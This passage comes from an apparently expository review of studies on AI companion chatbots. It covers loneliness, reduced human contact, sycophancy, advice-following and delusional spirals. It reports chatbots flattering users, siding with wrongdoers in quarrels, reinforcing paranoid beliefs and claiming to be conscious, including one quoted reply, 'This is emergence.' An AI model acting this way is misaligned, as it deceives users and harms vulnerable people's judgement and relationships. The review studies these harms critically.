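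Participants also knew that they were giving up AI. Some may have deliberately filled the time with friends, or guessed what the researchers expected and acted accordingly. Two weeks without AI may also feel like a novelty, so it isn't clear that the extra contact would last.

### A chatbot or another student

When chatbots replace time with other people, the harm depends partly on what users would have gained from that time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day.

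The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend. It listened, acknowledged feelings, asked follow-up questions and remembered earlier conversations. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the one-sentence journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it. Short-term relief is a common finding, and *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports it after 15-minute sessions.

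Li thinks reciprocity may explain the difference. Students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, so they received support without giving much. Another possible explanation is shared experience, since the human partners were also new to university. "Me too" from someone who is homesick may help more than a carefully worded reply. The trial can't separate the benefit of talking to a human from the benefit of talking to someone in the same position.

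The human pairs were also the most likely to continue after the study. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the chat rooms stayed open for an extra week. About 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users, and 3% of the journal group kept writing. Around a third of the pairs also exchanged contact details. Another student can invite someone to a games night or introduce them to friends, so a person who talks to a chatbot instead may miss those chances to meet people as well as the conversation.

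The trial shows what people may lose if chatbots replace time with others. It doesn't show that Sam's users saw less of other people, and the UBC team stress that it doesn't show chatbots making anyone lonelier. Any loss from replacing human contact will also vary from person to person. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a companion might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person. Without the chatbot, that person may spend the same time alone.

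### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively participants used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in them. The second survey also asked how much time per day participants had spent with other people in person over the past week.

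Participants who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between chatbot engagement and well-being could be explained by time spent with other people.

The calculation for intensity of use is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread around the average.

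1. Participants whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people.
2. Participants who spent one standard deviation more time with people had well-being 0.14 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for their chatbot use and earlier well-being.
3. Multiplying the two gives −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024. So one standard deviation more chatbot use goes with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower, by way of time with people.

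This effect is small. If 100 people stood in a line in order of well-being, it would move someone in the middle by about one place. A difference of three standard deviations in chatbot use, roughly the gap between a very light user and a very heavy one, would correspond to a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations in well-being.

The other two measures of engagement give almost the same result:

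| Engagement with chatbots | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Path through time in person | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Use for companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In Zhang and colleagues' data, lower in-person contact seems to explain only a minority of the link between heavier use and lower well-being, though they conclude that it is the main explanation. For intensity, the path through time in person is −0.024 and the remaining link is −0.06, so contact accounts for a little under 30% of the total of −0.084. The researchers seem to base their conclusion on the remaining link no longer being statistically significant once they accounted for time in person, even though it was still more than twice as large as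 the path through contact.

Among the 331 participants who were still using chatbots, contact accounted for an even smaller share of the total link between intensity and well-being, about a sixth. The remaining link was −0.11, which was statistically significant. Either heavy use is related to low well-being in other ways, or people who are already unhappy use chatbots more.

The measure of contact is also rough. It is a single question with six answers, from less than ten minutes a day to more than three hours. It counts time with colleagues and classmates as well as friends, but leaves out phone calls and messages. A user's nightly calls to her sister would not count, and someone who works in a busy shop would reach the top of the scale without seeing any friends.

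### Which came first?

The mediation analysis assumes that chatbot use reduces human contact and that reduced contact lowers well-being. The survey can't establish either step, because Zhang and colleagues measured all three in the same wave. They didn't ask about in-person time in the first survey, so they can show that heavy users spent less time with people in person than light users did, but not that anyone's in-person time had fallen.

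Suppose a Character.AI user loses her job. She no longer talks to colleagues, has more time to spend with chatbots, and is less happy. A later survey would record heavy chatbot use, little in-person contact and low well-being. It would record the same thing if the chatbot had drawn her away from people, or if she had become depressed, withdrawn from her friends and then started talking to chatbots for company. The multiplication could give −0.02 in all three cases.

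Research on loneliness is especially prone to reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause, because companies market companion chatbots as a remedy for loneliness.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being in the first survey, age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots. This accounts for participants who were unhappy at the start, but not for anything that went wrong in their lives during the year. The researchers also didn't adjust for employment, which affects both free time and contact with coworkers.

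The researchers tried to check whether timing mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. More use was still linked to lower well-being later, but the link weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to people's use a year earlier. Perhaps only recent use affects well-being, but the same pattern would appear if a bad few months both made people unhappy and led them to use chatbots.

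Dropout also makes changes over time hard to measure. About 63% of the original 1,182 participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the platform where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with less intensive chatbot use and lower well-being than those who didn't. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average leaves out many of the happier people, so it can't show how much anyone's satisfaction changed.

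Dropout can also distort the measured link between chatbot use and human contact. Chatbots would look more isolating than they are if heavy users with full social lives were especially likely to leave the study, and less isolating than they are if the most withdrawn users were.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each person's chance of returning and adjusting the results accordingly. The correction depends on the information used to make it, and the first survey didn't ask about time with other people. The researchers therefore couldn't directly check whether sociable or isolated users were more likely to drop out.

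### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Repeated surveys can help establish the order of events. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), they questioned people up to four times, at four-month intervals. Each time, between 26% and 30% said they had recently used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice about life decisions.

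Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

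Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would expect this difference, because how isolated people have felt lately can change quite easily, while their sense of being a connected person is part of a more stable self-image. Her explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

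Both measures support the finding that loneliness comes before social chatbot use. This fits the idea that people turn to chatbots for company they already lacked. A simple comparison of users and non-users will therefore exaggerate any harm, because some users were lonelier to begin with.

The evidence that chatbots then make loneliness worse is weaker, because something else may have caused both the chatbot use and the later isolation. Folk and Dunn partly addressed this by asking about major events such as moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people felt less connected after a breakup, but none of the events predicted an increase in chatbot use. Sudden upheavals therefore seem unlikely to explain the result, though a gradual change, such as a deteriorating marriage, still could.

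This study also lost participants, with only 979 of 2,149 people completing all four surveys. It measured how isolated people felt, not how much time they spent with others. If social chatbot use does increase feelings of isolation, users may be seeing fewer people, or seeing the same people and finding their company less satisfying.

### How far the evidence supports displacement

There is moderate evidence that AI assistants in general displace some human contact, but only weak evidence that emotional bonds with them do. The evidence on AI assistants in general comes mainly from one trial, by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who stopped using AI socialised more. No trial has shown that giving someone a companion chatbot reduces the time they spend with other people. The null results of the companion trials are weak evidence against displacement, because the trials used short daily sessions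 and compared them with tasks that took just as long.

Among people who chose a companion chatbot and kept using it, the best evidence is a link of −0.17 between how intensively they use it and how much time they spend with others in person. Some of this link probably reflects isolated people turning to chatbots, which Folk and Dunn's results suggest is common. If so, the average effect of chatbots is smaller than this figure, though it could still be large for some users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions, and these people have the fewest relationships to lose.

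A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers could recruit people who have used a companion for months, record how much time they spend with others, and then ask a randomly chosen half to stop using it for several weeks. They would need to count phone calls and messages as well as meetings, and to separate contact with friends from contact with colleagues. They could also question the users' friends and partners. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from people to a chatbot, those people lose company too, and a survey of chatbot users would miss that loss.

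## Does an agreeable chatbot make human company less satisfying?

People can see their friends as often as before but enjoy it less. A man who talks through every bad day with a chatbot may still have lunch with his brother on Saturdays. But he may mind more than he used to when his brother interrupts, looks at his phone or thinks the man owes his boss an apology. A survey that counts hours spent together would not detect this change.

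The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. An agreeable chatbot makes people feel understood with almost no effort.
2. They come to expect the same from other conversations.
3. Friends, relatives and partners fall short, so their company becomes less satisfying.
4. People confide in them less.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that tested much of this argument with 3,075 American adults. The researchers registered their plans in advance. They compared a sycophantic chatbot, told to support the user's views, with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, so any difference should come from the agreement rather than friendliness.

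### Feeling understood without the effort

People normally look to each other for understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of support they would want from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants valued understanding and care more from a person than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. They also valued validation more from a person, by 0.64 standard deviations. There was no clear difference for practical advice.

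Another 391 people discussed a problem of their own with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for understanding and care, and 0.73 higher for validation. They didn't find it clearly more informative. An agreeable chatbot therefore seems to provide the kinds of support people mainly want from each other.

Many people also prefer the sycophantic chatbot. In the last of the five studies, 500 people talked with each of three unlabelled chatbots: the sycophantic one, the neutral one and one that questioned their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, so these are first impressions, and people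 might tire of constant agreement.

### Do other people then fall short?

A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot slightly changed what people expected of a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to with their problem, and then to discuss it with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were predicting a conversation that hadn't happened, and the person might have understood them more easily than they expected.

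The three-week study is better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. Participants with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people.

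A gap of 0.19 points is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these products. That is true if the effect lasts, but a three-week study can't show whether the effect would grow, level off or fade.

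The choice of topics also made the study more likely to find an effect. Users discussed something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Agreement probably matters more in those conversations than in a chat about holiday plans. However, the study may have understated the effect in other ways, because many people talk to their chatbots for far longer than its participants did, and its software kept no memory between sessions.

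The result also calls for caution because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to look at but not as one of their main tests. And it suggests only that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people less satisfied with human company than a neutral one does, which could be true even if neither made them less satisfied than having no chatbot.

It is also uncertain whether a raised standard caused the difference in satisfaction. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot did not feel significantly less understood by other people, but they felt better understood by people than by the AI by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for participants with the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

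But the gap is one score minus another, and one of those scores measures how well people feel understood by the humans in their lives. Someone whose friends had been distant that week would probably have both a narrow gap and low satisfaction, whatever they thought of the chatbot. Feeling understood by the AI did not by itself explain the difference. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that chatbots raise people's standards for human company, but it is weak evidence for it.

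Another possible explanation is that a chatbot that always takes the user's side makes the user think less of other people. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were just as willing to consider that person's point of view, though twelve conversations might have a different effect.

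Some users say they expect more of people after using a chatbot. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a young man said he compared real people with his Grok companion, "the perfect model", and quickly noticed their faults. Another wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", although he knew this was unrealistic. One woman, however, thought talking to both an AI and real people kept her expectations realistic.

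A higher standard can also be good for someone, since becoming less satisfied with a bad relationship may be the right response. A participant whose former boyfriend never listened to her realised, after using a chatbot, that she wanted a partner who did. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), another interview study of people in AI romances, likewise found that comparing a human partner with a chatbot helped some people understand their feelings about the partner but made others less tolerant of ordinary friction.

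### Do people confide less?

After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had already talked about their problem enough. This could spare friends from hearing about the same problem repeatedly, but it could also mean that they never hear about it and can't help.

After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral version. The shift appeared early and persisted, and it was no larger among people with weak social networks. It resembles the change in preferences that Shi and colleagues found among ChatGPT users who discussed personal topics.

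These findings are about what people were inclined to do, and neither study shows that people stopped confiding in their friends. Zhang and colleagues did find less in-person contact among heavier users of Character.AI, but they could not establish the cause.

*Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) reports a more dramatic claim from research by Shaphali Gupta and colleagues. The researchers asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot that was either highly empathetic or more generic. Those who read about the empathetic one expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In a second experiment, with 350 students, the expected loss of connection to others was larger when students imagined the chatbot sitting in the room with them through augmented reality.

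This is weak evidence, because nobody's social ties changed and the students were only predicting how they would feel. They may have relied on the common belief that people who befriend chatbots withdraw from others.

### Making up after a quarrel

An agreeable chatbot can also affect a particular relationship by making someone less willing to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all the writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

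Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who asked a model about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It never said "you are right", and its measured tone may have made the flattery harder to notice. In the experiments that followed, participants rated sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective.

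Those experiments involved 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined having one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Approval reduced their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, and the reduction was 10%. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person, and found that 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

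The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. This may explain the replies' effect, since it is easier to feel blameless when nobody brings up the person you hurt.

People's willingness to make amends didn't detectably change when the reply had a friendly, human-like style, or when the researchers said that a human rather than an AI had written it. The harm therefore doesn't require an emotional bond. A bond could still increase the harm by bringing people back to the same agreeable chatbot after every argument, but neither Cheng's nor Ibrahim's team tested people who were already attached to one.

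Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. Part of the difference may arise because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because flattery made them less willing. This would fit the additional study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which flattery did not increase blame compared with neutral replies. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval, so a neutral chatbot may be a little sycophantic too.

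### Why difficulty might be worth keeping

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) say that relationships benefit from friction, meaning difficulty in pursuing a goal, often with frustration and correction. Friends disagree with us, need help at inconvenient times and tell us when we have behaved badly. They argue that working through these difficulties deepens a friendship and gives two people a shared history. A chatbot that agrees with everything provides neither correction nor a shared history.

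Zohar and colleagues also compare loneliness to hunger. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it prompts people to call a friend or accept an invitation. A chatbot that relieves the feeling may also remove the prompt. The evidence for this is mixed at best, since Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's study briefly wanted human company more.

Washing machines remove friction too, and few people want to go back to scrubbing clothes by hand. Zohar and colleagues reply that a washing machine removes difficulty that taught people little, whereas AI can also remove useful difficulty. They accept that friction helps only up to a point, beyond which it overwhelms people. But the research they cite for this pattern concerns effort in tasks, and they extend it to friendship largely by analogy. Some friction between people is also just bad treatment. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had a girlfriend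 who disliked him talking to anyone else, and he learned from his AI companion that a partner could encourage him instead.

How much a person loses from easy company probably depends on their age and circumstances. Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny a companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends. They worry more about adolescents, who are still learning how to form relationships. The studies by Ibrahim and colleagues included only adults.

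The ease of a chatbot's company may also weaken people's ability to support others. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said she found it hard to comfort people after constant validation from a chatbot. But she also said she had learned from the chatbot to pause before lashing out and had become more patient because of it.

### Easy conversation as practice

Shy or isolated people may find ordinary conversation so difficult that they avoid it, and an agreeable chatbot could give them a way to practise. Another woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* called her summer with a Replika companion "a trial run". It gave her pep talks and told her to talk to people, and she credits it with helping her make friends when she started college.

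The best evidence that practice with a chatbot can carry over to conversations with people comes from a trial of a program called Noora. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes the trial, which included 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 who had some difficulty responding with empathy. Half used Noora for four weeks while the other half waited. Noora made a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job, and asked the user to reply. It then praised the reply if it was supportive and suggested a better one if it wasn't.

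Each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a human partner before and after the practice period. Among those who had practised, the share of suitable empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51%, while the waiting group hardly changed. The improvement was large, but the skill is narrow, and the trial was very small and did not test whether anyone made more friends.

A second program taught people to handle conflict. In *Rehearsal* (2023), 40 people received a short video lesson and written guidance, and half of them also practised on simulated arguments. Each person then argued by text with a researcher who didn't know their group. Those who had practised made about twice as many constructive proposals (2.9 compared with 1.5) and used threats and other shows of power about a third as often (1.0 compared with 2.9).

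To make this work, the researchers had to make the chatbot less agreeable. When they simply asked a language model to play an angry opponent, it offered solutions before the user had done anything to warrant them. They therefore built software that predicted how a real opponent would respond to each message and gave way only when the user's approach justified it.

Both programs set users a difficult task and corrected their mistakes, which a companion chatbot that aims to please may never do. Lynn Kern Koegel, who led the Noora research, told Dolan that her team had not designed Noora to replace a friend. She also said that developers of similar apps rarely measure whether users improve outside the app.

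The evidence that companion chatbots work as practice for socializing is much weaker. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* reports encouraging results for a Korean chatbot called Luda Lee, but the study had no comparison group, so users might have improved anyway. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial had a comparison group and found no clear social benefit.

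Few people in AI relationships seem to describe them as practice for human ones. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found this description in 0.1% of the posts, or one or two. But someone who practised with a chatbot and then found a human partner would have little reason to keep posting there.

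## Do people follow harmful advice more readily from a chatbot they trust?

Bad advice from a chatbot usually hurts someone only if they act on it. The risk is the probability that the chatbot gives bad advice multiplied by the probability that the person follows it, and an emotional bond could raise either. If it raised each by 20%, the risk would rise by 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). A bond also brings people back for more conversations, which gives them more chances to receive bad advice.

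### How often the advice is harmful

Ordinary personal advice from a mainstream chatbot is rarely dangerous. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. The researchers trained a second AI model on ratings by clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors, and used it to block harmful replies. They later read the replies it had flagged and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, just under 1%, would have received at least one such message. This count excludes any harmful messages the filter missed.

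In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the top-voted advice on Reddit.

But small risks add up for frequent users. If every conversation carried the same independent 0.96% chance of a harmful reply, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 62% chance of receiving at least one. Real conversations aren't independent, and some of these replies would do little damage. Still, people who bond with a chatbot could receive more bad advice because they talk to it more.

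### Warmth and accuracy

Companies often build companion chatbots to be warm, and training a model for warmth can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and rewrote the replies to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

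The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. This was a large relative increase, since the original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), someone asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and go along with the idea.

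In this study, the warm models gave worse answers than the original models, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as suggesting that London is the capital of France. The gap did not change significantly when users said they felt close to the chatbot, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for it or deferred to it.

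Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. The researchers had expected warmth to reduce accuracy because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and language models learn from what people write.

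These were short questions with known answers, while much personal advice has no single right answer. Commercial companions may also be trained to sound warm in a different way.

### How often people act on it

In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. In a comparison group that had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions.

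People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice, and the rate was above 60% for advice with major consequences. But Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts, and some people may have said they followed the advice just to be agreeable.

More importantly, the filter had removed the harmful advice it detected. The trial therefore shows that people readily follow mostly sensible advice, but they might have rejected dangerous advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial described below, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

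The advice had no clear lasting benefit. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely to take advice and more likely to feel better. In every group, about 6–8% developed notably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the advice did not seem to cause extra harm of this kind.

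### Closeness and compliance

A chatbot that knows more about someone may be slightly more persuasive. Luettgau and colleagues randomly gave participants' personal details to some versions of the chatbot, and 77.7% of people followed the advice from those versions, compared with 73.6% for the others. The details may have made the advice more useful without making anyone feel closer to the chatbot. Sycophancy overall did not predict whether people followed the advice, though flattery did, but only in an analysis the researchers added after seeing the results.

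A longer trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), measured closeness as well. The researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or one with no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the five days and became more willing to take its advice. They also came to see it as more competent and useful, which may be why they trusted its advice more.

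Personalisation did not make people feel closer. After the first session, people who used either personalised chatbot were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take its advice than people who used the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. But on the first day the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember, so its instructions may have caused the difference.

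At the end, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants had to propose unusual uses for a household item, and the AI offered them ideas, some of which were impossible. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible ideas. This is reassuring about personalisation, but it is little evidence about the effect of bonds, because the groups felt equally close to their chatbots.

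The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues is closer to a direct test. People who used the sycophantic version had stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used the neutral version. But over the three weeks, their sense of being understood by the chatbot grew while their intention to follow its advice did not. If a deepening bond made people more compliant, both should have grown. A simpler explanation for their stronger intentions is that the chatbot endorsed what they already wanted to do.

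There are good reasons to suspect that bonds make people more compliant. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions could be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they may know intimate details about users who are attached to them. Fraudsters evidently think rapport works, since they often befriend people before asking for money. But *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people easier to influence. It cites a study in which people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while whether they saw it as conscious mattered less. People may defer to a chatbot as they would to an encyclopaedia, without any affection for it.

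There is therefore little direct evidence on whether people who bond with a chatbot are more likely to follow its advice. The trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, did not include advice-following among its main outcomes. A follow-up could test this safely by having the chatbot give some wrong answers in a quiz with a small cash prize, then checking whether people with the warmer version accepted more of them.

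### How a delusional spiral builds

Dohnány and colleagues compare a delusional spiral to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Their account runs roughly as follows:

1. The user offers a belief, such as that his colleagues are plotting against him.
2. The chatbot affirms it, because training on human approval has rewarded agreement.
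3. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable and impartial companion, and becomes more confident.
4. He states the belief more firmly. The model continues the text of the conversation, so its replies move further in the same direction.
5. He spends less time with people who might contradict him, and more with the chatbot.

People may count each affirmation from a chatbot as new evidence, so repetition can make them more confident. Suppose someone gives a theory a 1% chance of being true and treats each affirmation as 1.5 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Ten affirmations would raise her confidence to 37%, and twenty would raise it to 97%. But she would be wrong to treat the replies as independent evidence, because the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not the theory was true.

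Careful reasoning might not protect a user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that this user could still spiral into delusion. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims did not solve the problem, and neither did telling the user that it might be sycophantic. A chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false by mentioning only the facts that favour that person's theory.

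Dohnány and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, in 300 short conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, though, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce the paranoia.

Studies of real people have found mixed evidence on whether a chatbot's affirmation makes them more confident. Sycophantic replies made people surer of their own beliefs in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026). But in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain than those who used a neutral one.

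There is also some evidence that people may become less open to outside correction. After five days of asking a chatbot for advice, two of the three groups in Akbulut and colleagues' trial reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. The third group, whose chatbot had a profile of them, did not. The trial did not record whether anyone stopped asking other people.

### What the conversations contain

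*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can describe spirals but can't show how common they are. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time, so the study's percentages are approximate.

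Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots described the user or the conversation as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2%. One chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." All 19 users treated the chatbot as conscious at some point, and all expressed friendship or love for it.

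Many of the delusions were about the relationship itself. Some users feared that the company would erase a companion they believed was conscious, and developed rituals or coded messages to bring it back in a new chat. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of a character. Others treated it more as a research partner and believed they were discovering fantastical technologies together. Several people's careers and relationships suffered, and one person died by suicide.

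In the romantic cases, it is hard to separate the bond from the delusion. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious, loves him and is in danger has a strong motive to trust what it says, and that belief is itself part of the delusion.

Declarations of love were often mutual. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people may have been more romantic in conversations they already wanted to continue. Users were less likely than usual to express delusions just after a declaration of love.

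The study had no comparison group of people who were attached to a chatbot but not deluded. Many such people probably exchange declarations of love with a chatbot too, so these messages aren't a reliable warning sign on their own.

### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to test whether the chatbots influenced users or merely echoed them. They built a statistical model that predicts from earlier messages whether the next one will endorse a delusion. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions became significantly worse.

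Each delusional message influences later messages, and this influence fades from its initial level. The table gives the influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 2.7. The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, its value for the chatbot's influence on itself is 1.25 × 0.5^(3 ÷ 2.52) ≈ 0.55.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns |
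|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's effect on the user lasted longer, but both had almost disappeared after three turns. Each side's influence on its own later messages lasted much longer, and the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four effects on average over the conversations. Once a chatbot has endorsed a theory, it tends to keep endorsing it, probably because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues.

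### Did the illness come first?

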